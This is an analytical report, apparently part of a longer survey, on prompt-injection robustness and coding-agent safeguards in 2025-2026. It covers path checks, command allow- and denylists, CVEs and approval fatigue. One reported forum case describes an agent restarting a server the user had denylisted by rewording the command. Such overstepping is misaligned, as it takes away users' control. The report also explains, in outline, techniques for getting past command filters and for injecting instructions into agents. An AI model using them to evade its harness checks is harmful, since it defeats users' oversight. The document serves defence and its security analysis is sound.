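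Attacks again transferred more easily from robust models to weak ones than the reverse. The 44 attacks in the replay set that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, worked on Opus. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), highlights the same pattern, which suggests that the few attacks that beat a well-trained model exploit something that models have in common.

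Gray Swan held more rounds of the contest in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from Reflection AI. By the autumn, the best models were very good at resisting the attacks that people had found in the contest. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that such attacks succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) had reported that the company's latest models saturated the commonly used tests, and presented an automated attacker as a harder test.

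But attacks reused from an earlier contest are again a fixed test. The "swarms" paper also describes groups of AI agents that work together to write new attacks and adapt them to the target. The strongest of these groups still succeeded against the most robust models. The improvement has also been uneven. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found that on average 19.6% of attack runs compromised the agent, and that GPT-5 did worse than the smaller GPT-5 Nano.

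On this evidence, known attacks succeed much less often against the best models than they once did. Attackers who adapt still get through, though they now need more skill or computing power.

### What a contest's success rate measures

Contests pay people to attack, which can both lower and raise the attack success rate. Participants often make thousands of attempts, with little or no penalty for failure, and many of these are careless or experimental, which lowers the rate. Once somebody finds a method that works, others can reuse it for points, which raises the rate. In Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, 63 nearly identical attacks from a single template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large set of successful attacks may be mostly one attack repeated.

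A low success rate per attempt can also mislead, because attackers can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and in 24 of the 37 scenarios no attack succeeded against Opus 4.5. Still, Dziemian and colleagues found that successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace for every model, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

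In some ways the contests were easier than real attacks. Participants in Gray Swan's late 2025 contest could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker would often have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But a real attacker may have months, and may be able to try again after seeing how the agent responded.

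The tasks were also artificial. Protecting six characters or stopping one kind of email is much narrower than supervising a programmer's shell, and most of the agents ran with simulated tools. Gray Swan's contest of October and November 2026 partly addressed this by targeting the harnesses that vendors ship. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports a prize fund of $300,000 and the view of Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models. That is partly good news, but it means that few successful attacks in a contest could reflect a shortage of skilled attackers.

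None of these contests tested a denylist of shell commands, so their results don't give a failure rate for one. The closest comparison is SaTML's Python filter, which failed even though it had to recognise only one known string, while a command denylist has to recognise every harmful command. Dziemian and colleagues conclude from their results that better-trained models won't be enough, and recommend designs that limit what an agent can do after an injection succeeds.

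## Early and mid-2025: keeping a coding agent in its project folder

The most obvious way to limit a coding agent is to keep it in the project folder, much as Auto-GPT's developers tried to do with its workspace. Claude Code's harness checks the paths that the model passes to the file tools, and it returns the shell to the project folder after a command has left it. This reset affects only where the next command starts and doesn't limit what that command can access.

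### How the directory reset works

A program can refer to a file by its full path, which starts at the top of the disk, or by a relative path, which starts from the working directory. Unlike a full path, a relative path can refer to different files depending on the working directory, so a request to delete the folder `build` deletes whichever `build` is in that directory.

Claude Code runs each shell command in a separate process, according to Anthropic's description of the agent's tools. A change of folder would normally be lost when the process ends, so the harness has to carry it over to the next command. It does this only if the command ran in the foreground, finished without reporting an error, and ended inside the project folder or another folder the user has added. If the command ended anywhere else, the next one starts in the project folder, and the harness adds a note about the reset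 to the result the model receives. Subagents, which the main agent starts to handle part of a task, never carry over a change of folder.

The added line matters because the model knows its location only from the text in its prompt. In a bug report about the code editor Cursor, *Shell working_directory ignored in multi-repo workspaces*, a user describes an agent whose shell tool reported the wrong current folder. The agent relied on the tool's output even though the user had warned it beforehand. The user suggested that the tool look up the real folder after each command instead of repeating the one the agent had requested. In a similar case, when a slow command moves to the background in Claude Code, any folder change inside it is lost, and Claude Code adds a notice to the result that later commands will not start in the new folder.

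### Three harmless commands

Suppose a project is in a folder called `shop`, which has a subfolder, `tests`. A separate folder, `archive`, is next to `shop` and contains some old price lists. The agent runs three commands, and the user approves each one.

| Command | Working directory before | Where the command ends | Working directory after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go into `tests` and list the files | `shop` | `shop/tests` | `shop/tests` |
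| Go to `archive` and list the files | `shop/tests` | `archive` | `shop` (reset) |
| Copy a price list, given by its full path in `archive`, to a new file called `prices` | `shop` | `shop` | `shop` |

The first change of folder carries over because `tests` is part of the project. The second doesn't, so the third command creates `prices` in `shop`, which is probably the intended location. Without the reset, the file would have gone into `archive` and could have overwritten an older file of the same name.

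But the third command also read a file in `archive`, although its working directory was `shop` throughout. The reset could not prevent this, because a running process can open any file that the user's account can open. The second command had also finished its work in `archive` before the reset. If it had deleted the price lists instead of listing them, moving the shell back to `shop` would not have restored them.

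### What the reset prevents

The reset guards against a mistake that users report. *Bug Report*, a complaint about Google's coding agent Antigravity, describes "directory drift", in which the agent read code or ran commands in projects unrelated to the one the user had asked about. The user says the agent then invented dependencies and classes based on the wrong project. This is one user's account and doesn't show how often such drift happens, but a mistaken edit in the wrong project can be hard to notice because nobody is looking there.

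Changing folders can confuse an agent even when it stays within the project. A developer's short note, *If you find Claude Code struggle with working dir*, explains that Claude lost track of its location because later commands kept running in the new folder. On 9 June 2025, according to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Code gained a setting that makes every command start in the project folder, even if an earlier command changed folders. With this setting, the agent has to use longer paths when it works in a subfolder for a while.

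The same release let users add working directories when starting a session, which is useful for a programmer whose website and server code are in separate folders. The file tools can read files in an added folder without a permission prompt, and edits there follow the same rules as edits in the project. Someone who adds a folder just to stop the shell from returning to the project folder therefore also gives the agent more access.

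The reset offers almost no protection against an injected instruction, because the attacker can have the model use full paths or do everything in a single command before the reset happens.

### Finding out where a path leads

The harness can control the file tools much more precisely than the shell. When the model calls a tool to read or edit a file, the path is a separate argument and the harness opens the file itself. It can reject the call before opening the file, without having to interpret a shell command. It still has to check correctly whether the path is inside the project, and in 2025 researchers found products that made this check incorrectly in two different ways.

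A folder check can fail if it compares only the beginnings of path names. Suppose the project folder is called `shop`, and the programmer keeps an earlier version beside it in `shop-old`. Every path in `shop-old` begins with the same characters as the path of `shop`, so the check accepts files in `shop-old` even though they are outside the project folder. Comparing the paths one folder name at a time fixes this, because `shop` and `shop-old` then count as different names.

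The other involves symbolic links. If a link in `shop` points to a file somewhere else, every folder name in the path is correct, but the file is outside the project. The harness can't refuse all links, because programmers need them for tasks such as sharing one settings file among several projects. Instead, it must canonicalize the path, the step missing from AutoGPT's denylist. It must resolve every part of the path, because any folder along the way can also be a link.

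Each fix corrects only one of the two mistakes. Even with links resolved, the path of `shop-old` still begins with the same characters as the path of `shop`, and comparing folder names doesn't detect links.

A link can change after the check, so Claude Code now confirms, when a tool opens the file, that the path still leads to the approved location, according to Anthropic's guide to permissions. Just resolving a path that refers to another computer on the network may contact that computer, and on Windows this can send it the user's credentials. Claude Code's file-reading tools therefore have a separate permission check for network paths.

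### The advisories of July and August 2025

Elad Beber, a researcher at the security firm Cymulate, reported three flaws of these kinds in Anthropic's software. Two were in a filesystem server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents use tools running as separate programs. The server lets an agent read and write files, and is supposed to limit it to folders the user has allowed. The third was in Claude Code.

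| Flaw | Product | Mistake | Affected versions | Severity (CVSS 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53110 | Filesystem server | Compared beginnings of paths | Before 0.6.4 or 2025.7.1 | 7.3 |
| CVE-2025-53109 | Filesystem server | Allowed access through links | Before 0.6.4 or 2025.7.1 | 7.3 |
| CVE-2025-54794 | Claude Code | Compared beginnings of paths | Before 0.2.111 | 7.7 |

The figures for the server come from NVD's *CVE-2025-53110 Detail* (2025) and *CVE-2025-53109 Detail* (2025), both published on 2 July. Users had to upgrade the server, but the records differ slightly on which version was safe. NVD lists 0.6.4 as a fix for the older series of version numbers. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) lists 0.6.2 as the last affected version in that series and names no fixed one. All the records list 2025.7.1 as fixed, so it was the sensible version to install.

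According to NVD's *CVE-2025-54794 Detail* (2025), an attack on Claude Code required a folder whose path began with the same characters as the working directory's, or the ability to create one. The attacker also had to get text into what the model was reading. Both conditions are plausible, since programmers keep old copies of a project beside the current one, and coding agents routinely read text written by strangers.

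Most Claude Code users had the fix before Anthropic published its advisory about the flaw on 4 August 2025. OSV's *GHSA-pmw4-pwvc-3hx2* (2025), which reproduces the advisory, explains that the update had installed automatically for users with the standard settings. Anthropic had also forced everyone on versions before 1.0.24 to update. The advisory's title refers to the "Research Preview" of Claude Code, although Claude Code had been generally available since 22 May 2025.

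Severity scores depend on who assigns them and how. The scores in the table use version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Under version 3.1, GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) rates the link flaw at 9.6, which is critical instead of high. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, similarly gives the Claude Code flaw 9.1 under version 3. The official score for the filesystem server also oddly counts harm to the confidentiality of other systems but not of the server's own, even though the flaws expose files the server was meant to withhold.

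There is no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaws when they became public. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no known exploitation in its notes to MITRE's *Claude Code Research Preview has a Path Restriction Bypass* (2025). GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, reproduces the same finding for CVE-2025-53110.

NVD's *CVE-2026-25722 Detail* (2026) describes a later flaw, in which Claude Code failed to properly validate a change of folder when the same command also wrote a file. An injected instruction could use this to change files in protected folders, such as the one for Claude Code's own settings, without the user's confirmation. The directory reset would not have helped, because a project's settings folder is inside the project. Anthropic fixed the flaw, which also has a severity of 7.7, in version 2.0.57. In Manual mode, where the user answers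 the approval prompts, Claude Code now asks for approval when it can't tell which folder a command's output will go to after a change of folder.

### Rules for files outside the project in late 2026

By default, a Claude Code session has access to the folder where the user started it and any folders the user has added. In Manual mode, the file-reading tools require the user's approval to open anything else, except files that Claude Code itself needs. In the mode that bypasses approval, they can open files outside those folders without it.

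Users who want a firmer limit can turn on settings that stop the file tools from reading outside the project folder, writing outside it, or both. These settings apply in every mode, including the one that bypasses approval. Anthropic added the setting for writes on 30 October 2026, more than a year after the path advisories.

Links now have explicit rules. A permission applies only if both the path the model requested and the file's real location match it, while a prohibition applies if either one does. If the model tries to edit a link directly, the tool refuses and names the link's target. If a folder along the path is a link that leads outside the project, the mode that normally accepts edits automatically does not accept that edit. Before version 2.1.268, a prohibition that named a linked folder on macOS or Linux did not cover the same folder under its real path.

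Checks on shell commands are less consistent. Claude Code treats a built-in set of commands as read-only, such as those that list folders or print files, and runs them without a prompt in every mode unless the user has blocked outside reads. A shell command could therefore print an outside file without a prompt, even though opening the same file with the file tool might trigger one. When a command sends its output to a file, the harness checks that file's path as if the model were editing it directly. It also checks the paths in commands that copy or move files, but until 9 November 2026 it skipped these checks when the model gave the copying program's full path instead of its short name. AutoGPT's denylist had failed in 2024 because of much the same difference in spelling.

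The boundary can move during a session. With the version-control system Git, programmers can keep an extra working copy of a project, called a worktree, in another folder. Claude Code has a tool that lets the model move the session into a worktree, and the model's write access moves with it. Before version 2.1.206, the model could do this without asking the user, even when the worktree was outside the usual location. The user now has to approve such a move. A project's shared settings can also list additional folders, but Claude Code ignores that list until the user confirms in a dialog that they trust the project. In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a command that lets users move a session to a different project, which the model cannot call (Anthropic, 2026).

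The user still needs operating system isolation to stop a script from changing files outside the project. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, this isolation also restricts any programs that a command starts.

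## July 2025 to October 2026: command lists and text patterns in coding agents

When a coding agent opens a file with its file tool, the harness receives the path as a separate argument and can check it directly. A shell command arrives as a line of text, so the harness must determine which words are programs, which are data, and which the shell will turn into something else. Between July 2025 and October 2026, researchers found mistakes in how Cursor, Claude Code, Roo Code, Mistral Vibe and other products did this. Most of the failed checks were allowlists, and some were denylists.

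### Cursor's denylist

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. By default, it asked the user to approve every terminal command. Users could instead turn on auto-run, which ran commands without asking, and write a denylist of commands that the agent should not run without approval.

The denylist could fail without an attacker. In *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, a user of version 1.2.1 describes adding npm, a program that can start a web server, to the denylist because the agent kept starting the server at the wrong moment. The agent then started it anyway with a command that set a variable before naming the program, as programmers often do. The filter presumably looked for the program's name only at the start of the command.

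On 22 July 2025, Information Security Buzz reported that Mustafa Naamneh and Micah Gold of the firm Backslash Security had found four ways for a compromised agent to run a forbidden command:

- encode the command, so that its name does not appear in the text;
- place it inside another command, using notation that makes the shell run the inner one;
- save it in a script file and run the file;
- put quotation marks inside the command's name, which the shell removes before it looks for the program.

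The quotation marks were the most serious problem for the denylist, because there are infinitely many ways to add them to a forbidden command without changing what it does, and the list cannot include every version. The researchers added that an agent able to run any command could also get around Cursor's separate protections against deleting files and changing files outside the project.

According to the researchers, Cursor first responded that users could have written fuller lists. Forbidding the shell programs themselves would have blocked the encoded and nested commands, and forbidding the program that makes a file executable would have made scripts harder to run. Naamneh and Gold replied that Cursor encouraged users to rely on the denylist and then blamed them when it failed. They compared this to blaming someone for leaving one of 500 doors unlocked in a building advertised as secure.

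This account of Cursor's position comes from its critics, and Cursor may have explained it better. A fuller list would have caught more accidents. But to follow the advice, users would have needed to know more about shells than the filter's developers had accounted for. Adding names also would not have stopped the quotation-mark bypass, which works on any name.

Cursor 1.3, released on 29 July 2025, replaced the denylist for auto-run with an allowlist, The Hacker News reported. Backslash Security later described the denylist as "pretty much useless against simple manipulation".

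Some Cursor users missed the denylist. In *Is Cursor Agent denylist not on settings UI now?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, someone asks for a way to approve high-risk commands every time while harmless ones run automatically. The thread also contains a complaint that the agent could delete project files without approval, even though Cursor said the command was running in a sandbox. A sandbox does little to protect a project if the agent can write to the project folder. These users would have benefited from a short list of commands that always require approval, alongside the allowlist, like the "ask" rules in Claude Code.

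### Three ways to get past a command check

The published failures mostly fall into three classes. They overlap, but each needs a different repair.

**The filter and the shell parse the same text differently**, so the harness approves one command and the shell runs another. Cursor's filter had this problem with nested commands and quotation marks. CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists this as "Interpretation Conflict". A shell's notation for quotes, variables, wildcards and nested commands is complicated, and a filter that gets one detail wrong may approve a command it should have blocked. This affects both denylists and allowlists.

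**A permitted program can start another.** Even correctly parsing a command may therefore reveal little about what will run. An extreme example is mcp-shell, a tool server that advertises secure command execution. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55581* (2026), its default Docker settings included a shell among the permitted programs, and the allowlist checked only the first word of each command. A command that began with the shell's name could therefore run almost anything.

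The other program can also be named in a file instead of in the command. Git reads settings from each project, and some of those settings name programs for Git to start. NVD's *CVE-2026-67623 Detail* describes such a flaw in Mistral Vibe, a coding agent from the French company Mistral. Its harness regularly ran Git to see which files had changed but did not turn off this feature, so an attacker's project could make Git start any program the attacker chose. A text filter could not detect the attack from the command, which was harmless in itself and the same every time. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight flaws involving Git settings in seven coding agents, and four of the flaws still had no patch.

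**A permitted program has options that change what it does.** A search program may have an option that writes its results to a file, or one that runs another program on each file it finds. In *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, the security firm Trail of Bits tested three popular, unnamed agents. A single prompt could make each agent run code the testers chose, without the user's approval. One agent had a short list of safe commands and used text patterns to block well-known dangerous options. The testers found two permitted programs with options that the patterns did not cover.

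Developers can't forbid all command-line options, because ordinary work depends on them. To forbid only the dangerous ones, they have to know every option of every permitted program, and common tools together have hundreds. Trail of Bits calls allowlists of safe commands "fundamentally flawed" unless the commands run in a sandbox.

### Claude Code's default allowlist and read-only check

Claude Code asks for approval less often if it can recognise harmless commands. Several of its early vulnerabilities arose because it misjudged which commands were harmless. An attacker needed prompt injection to reliably exploit the vulnerabilities described below.

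One mistake was in the list itself. GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) describes a default allowlist so broad that an injected instruction could make Claude Code read a file and send its contents over the network without asking the user. Reading a file is usually harmless, as are many network requests, but together they can leak a password. The flaw can be explained without any of the three classes, because the harness could have matched every command correctly and still approved too much. Anthropic corrected the list in version 1.0.4.

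Parsing was a more persistent problem. Mend.io's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025) describes an error that let an untrusted command run without the approval prompt in Claude Code versions before 1.0.20. The advisory's title attributes the error to a command that normally only prints text. In September 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2025-58764* (2025) reported a similar error involving a search program, which NVIDIA's AI security testing team had found. Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting @anthropic-ai/claude-code package* (2025) lists the fix in version 1.0.105.

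The most instructive case is CVE-2025-66032, reported by RyotaK of the Japanese firm GMO Flatt Security. Claude Code used text patterns to judge whether a command was read-only, and ran it without approval if so. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), the check mishandled the short, often one-letter forms of program options. It also mishandled a shell variable that controls how the shell separates words, so the harness and the shell could split the same command into different arguments. Either flaw could let a command that appeared read-only run an attacker's code.

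Anthropic's fix in version 1.0.93 made the harness approve only arguments known to be safe, instead of trying to recognise dangerous ones. An option the developers had overlooked would now trigger an approval prompt, whereas before it might have run without one. Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended this approach fifty years earlier for the same reason.

Most users received the fix well before the advisory appeared on 3 December 2025. The fixed version, 1.0.93, was out by mid-September, since the later 1.0.105 was available by then. The severity scores again differ. GitLab rates the flaw 8.8, while INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) lists 9.8 under version 3 of the scoring system and 8.7 under version 4.

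A list of permitted arguments still relies on the harness to identify the arguments correctly. In February 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-24887* reported another parsing error, this time involving `find`, which searches for files but can also delete them or run a command on each one. Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for @anthropic-ai/claude-code in npm*, a list from early 2026, includes two advisories about `sed`, a command-line text editor. In both cases, `sed` commands could write files they should not have been able to. The second advisory appeared about three months after the first, and GitLab says version 2.0.55 fixed that flaw.

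Judging by their titles, nine of the 20 advisories on that list concern the checks on commands. That share is high partly because many researchers were examining those checks, and partly because Anthropic is willing to publish an advisory when a command skips the approval prompt.

### Allowlists in Cursor and Gemini CLI

Cursor's allowlist could also be bypassed. NVD's *CVE-2025-54131 Detail* (2025) describes how an attacker could hide an unlisted command inside a permitted one in versions before 1.3. Naamneh and Gold had found the same nesting problem in the denylist. Cursor fixed the allowlist in version 1.3, the release that replaced the denylist with it.

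On the day of that release, the AI security firm HiddenLayer reported another gap to Cursor. Shells have a shorthand that expands one expression into several words. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) explains that Cursor's parser mishandled this shorthand, so an unlisted command written with it could run inside a permitted one. Cursor said the fix would take time. It was still working on the fix in late September and confirmed it on 5 November, more than three months after the report. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62354* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10.

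Cursor told HiddenLayer that the allowlist was "best-effort, not a security boundary" and that determined agents or prompt injection might bypass it. Cursor recommended the sandbox, which was then available only on macOS.

NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* describes a failure involving shell built-ins, which are commands that the shell runs itself without starting a separate program. Some of them ran in Cursor without approval even though they weren't on the allowlist. They could set or remove environment variables, the settings that a shell passes to the programs it starts. A trusted program might then behave differently the next time the agent ran it. The effect is similar to adding a dangerous option to a command, except that the command looks the same as when the user decided to trust it. Cursor fixed this in version 2.3, and NVD published the record in January 2026.

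Google's terminal agent, Gemini CLI, had a similar problem in July 2025. The Hacker News describes an attack by the firm Tracebit that works on a user who has allowed one harmless command, such as a text search, and then asks the agent to work with a stranger's project. Instructions in the project's context file could get the agent to send private data to the attacker, and errors in how Gemini CLI displayed commands helped hide this. Google fixed the flaws in version 0.1.14.

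Cursor's documentation is now a little clearer about what users should expect. An earlier version called the allowlist "not a security guarantee" and warned that bypasses were possible, while the current one describes all approval modes as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary." It is still unclear whether a bypass counts as a breach of a security boundary. Cursor fixes these flaws, and they receive CVE numbers with high severity scores, which is roughly how vendors treat such a breach.

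Anthropic is more consistent about which bypasses it treats as vulnerabilities. It publishes advisories when an attacker can make Claude Code run a command without the approval it should have required. When a deny rule misses the same command written differently, Anthropic documents this as a known limit of the rule. The user's other rules and the current permission mode still apply, so the user would normally get a prompt in Manual mode, but the command would probably run in the mode that bypasses approval.

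### Roo Code and the advisories of October 2026

Roo Code, an open-source agent for code editors, had a longer series of parsing failures. The flaws affected only users who had turned on automatic approval, which was off by default.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-57771* (2025) describes how Roo Code's parser mishandled two ways of starting another command on the same line. The developers fixed this in version 3.25.5. Two weeks later, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58370* (2025) reported that the parser also mishandled variables, and the developers fixed that in version 3.26.0. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-63108 Detail*, the parser also replaced some variable expressions with placeholders before looking for nested commands, so it missed any inside those expressions.

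Two more advisories concern small differences between the parser and the shell's grammar. VulnCheck's *Roo-Code 3.54.0 Auto-Approve Bypass via Shell Parser Word-Boundary Mismatch* describes a difference in where a comment begins, which makes the parser ignore text that the shell runs. VulnCheck's *Roo-Code 3.54.0 Auto-Approve Bypass via Shell Command Pipe Operator* describes a parser that does not recognize one of the symbols that join two commands, so it approves both after checking only the first. Each mistake would probably have been easy to correct, but the developers had ended the project, archiving its code on 16 May 2026, a day after releasing version 3.54.0. The extension can still be installed.

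Another flaw in Roo Code was among five advisories about coding agents and related software published between 13 and 16 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten*, a report for the German site KIberblick, explains that Roo Code used a regular expression to remove instructions about where to send a command's output before comparing the command with its lists. The expression removed slightly too much, so the command being checked looked like a harmless one that printed some text, but the shell used the original line and ran that text.

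Mistral Vibe's guardrail failed even though it used a proper shell parser. An attacker could put a nested command inside a variable's quoted value. The parser correctly treated it as plain text, but a shell feature then interpreted that text as a command at run time. A parser that only examines the line before it runs can miss this unless its developers know about the feature and make the harness ask the user for approval whenever it appears. Mistral released the fix on 12 September, a month before the advisory.

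The other three advisories did not involve command lists. JetBrains' Junie CLI and Z.ai's ZCode could start tool servers named in a project's settings files, and opening the project in ZCode was enough to start them. A settings entry can contain a command, so a stranger's project could run one without the model issuing it.

The last concerned the Python version of the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents. When an application resumed an earlier session, the kit passed the session's identifier to Claude Code without checking it. If the identifier began with a hyphen, Claude Code treated it as an option, and one of Claude Code's options can make it start another program. Only applications that accepted identifiers from outsiders were at risk. Cornelißen notes that Anthropic fixed this on 17 July, three months before the advisory.

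The table lists the main cases and the date each became public. "Reading" means that the filter and the shell read the text differently. "Launching" means that a permitted program or a settings file could start another program. "Options" means that an option or setting changed what a program did.

| Product | Check | Failure | Fix | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Denylist | Reading, launching | Removed in 1.3 | 22 July 2025 |
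| Cursor | Allowlist | Reading | 1.3 | 1 August 2025 |
| Claude Code | Approval check | Reading | 1.0.20 | 4 August 2025 |
| Claude Code | Default allowlist | List too broad | 1.0.4 | 18 August 2025 |
| Roo Code | Allowlist | Reading | 3.25.5 | 22 August 2025 |
| Cursor | Allowlist | Reading | 2.0 | 26 November 2025 |
| Claude Code | Read-only patterns | Reading, options | 1.0.93 | 3 December 2025 |
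| Cursor | Allowlist | Options, through built-in commands | 2.3 | 14 January 2026 |
| mcp-shell | Default allowlist | Launching | 0.6.0 | 25 August 2026 |
| Mistral Vibe | Allowlist | Reading | 2.25.4 | October 2026 |
| Roo Code | Allowlist | Reading | None, project ended | October 2026 |
| Junie CLI | None on project's servers | Launching | 26.8.3 | October 2026 |
| ZCode | None on project's servers | Launching | Unclear | October 2026 |
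| Claude Agent SDK | None on session identifier | Options, launching | 0.2.121 | 16 October 2026 |

### Passing arguments separately

A harness can start a program by giving a shell a line of text to interpret, or by giving the operating system the program's name and a list of arguments. With the second method, no shell interprets the arguments, so quotation marks and the notation for nested commands have no special meaning. The harness can then check exactly what the program will receive.

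This removes the mismatch between filter and shell, but it doesn't make options safe. Suppose the model searches for files that mention a certain word, and the harness passes that word to a search program. If the "word" begins with a hyphen, the program may treat it as an option. Many command-line programs recognise a marker that ends the options, and treat everything after it as data. If the harness puts this marker before the word, the program searches the files for the word and probably finds nothing.

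Trail of Bits recommends that developers use this marker and run commands without a shell. It also suggests giving the model a dedicated tool for each job instead of a general command line. A search tool, for example, accepts a search term and a folder, and the harness builds the command. One of the three agents it tested worked this way, but its commands lacked the marker, and the testers exploited it through the search term. The Claude Agent SDK had much the same flaw in its handling of session identifiers.

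Dedicated tools work better for searching and reading than for the rest of programming. Coding agents often combine several programs in one line, and they need to build and test projects whose tools nobody could list in advance. Passing arguments separately doesn't help when the permitted program is meant to run the project's code. When the harness calls Git for its own purposes, it has to turn off the Git settings that start other programs.

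### Parsing first, and asking when that fails

If an agent needs a real shell, the harness should parse the command before comparing it with any rule. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code splits a line into commands and runs it without a prompt only if every command qualifies. A prohibition applies if any command matches, including one nested inside another command or a loop. The harness also ignores certain wrappers, such as a program that only sets a time limit for another, so a rule about running tests still applies to tests with a time limit.

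Its deny rules apply regardless of any variables set at the start of a command, so a deny rule would have stopped the npm command that surprised the Cursor user. Its allow rules apply only if those variables are on a list of known safe ones, because a variable can change what a trusted program does.

Other rules deal with commands that can do more than they appear to. A general permission for `find` does not cover searches that delete files or run commands. Claude Code asks before running a command that enters a folder and then runs Git there, because Git may start programs that the folder specifies. It also asks when a wildcard might match a file whose name would be read as a dangerous option, and when a command changes the variable that tells the shell where to look for programs.

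Users still have to close some gaps themselves. Some tools run another command in a prepared environment, such as a container, and a general permission for one of these tools covers any command that follows its name. Anthropic advises writing a separate rule for each inner command. It also calls patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile". A rule meant to match downloads from one website can fail to match them if the command puts an option before the address or stores the address in a variable. Anthropic suggests blocking general download programs and giving the model a web tool that checks the site's name.

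According to Anthropic, Claude Code in Manual mode prompts the user unless it can parse the whole command and classify it as read-only. It always prompts for commands longer than 10,000 characters because it can't analyse them. This is a sensible default for an allowlist, because an unfamiliar but harmless command leads at worst to an extra prompt. It also gives some protection against shell features the developers overlooked, provided the parser detects the failure. In the Mistral Vibe and Roo Code cases, the parsers returned wrong results without signalling a failure.

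Asking the user for approval can be too weak a way to enforce a denylist. VPNCentral's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains* describes an older version of Claude Code that could show an approval prompt, instead of refusing, when a forbidden command was part of a chain of more than 50 commands. An administrator who had forbidden the command would have depended on the user to read the whole chain. A harness that can't tell whether a prohibition applies should refuse the chain and let the model split it into shorter ones.

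Even with all this parsing, a rule still checks the text of a command, and Anthropic says it "isn't a security boundary around the program". A forbidden program may run if the model calls it by its full path or through another shell. Anthropic directs users to the sandbox for limits on file and network access that don't depend on a command's wording. Trail of Bits also recommends the sandbox as the primary control.

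## 2025 and 2026: approval prompts and the classifiers that replaced them

When no list determines whether a command may run, the harness has traditionally asked the user, who knows things that no list contains, such as whether a folder is disposable or a database is only for testing. In 2026, the makers of Claude Code, Codex and Cursor each introduced a second language model that could make most of these decisions, partly because they had concluded that users were approving requests without reading them.

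### What an approval prompt shows

In Claude Code's Manual mode, a prompt shows the command and a short description, such as "Run the test suite". The user can refuse the command, approve it once, or approve it and save a rule that lets similar commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says the option to save a rule appears only when the prompt can display everything the rule would allow.

The prompt doesn't show what the command will do to the user's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to the incident in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. Some commands were too complicated to interpret, and some short ones ran a script whose contents the prompt didn't show.

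### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), which reported that users accepted 93% of approval prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Neither figure shows that users were careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97 of them. To measure attention, we would need to know how many harmful requests users received and how many they refused. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task. But people may reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach, so this comparison doesn't show whether users were careless either.

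Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the experiment and did not know which behaviour the study measured. Once in each session, the research company running the study replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

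Fatigue could explain that decline, but it can't fully explain the misses, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. They also had none of their own files at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test could do real harm, so developers on their own machines might be more careful.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or requests to read secrets without close review. The sample wasn't representative, but the results suggest that careful code review is a poor guide to how carefully someone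 reviews approval prompts.

Code review shows a similar pattern. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared reviewers' earlier and later decisions on code changes submitted by agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into their comments. The approval rate for changes written by people fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this better than justified trust alone.

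However, asking less often doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people without a professional software background. They supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group answered a prompt for every action. Another wrote rules in advance and received 10.9 prompts on average, but blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the first group. The rule-writing group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, and most of the overreach that it let through went through because a participant approved it when asked.

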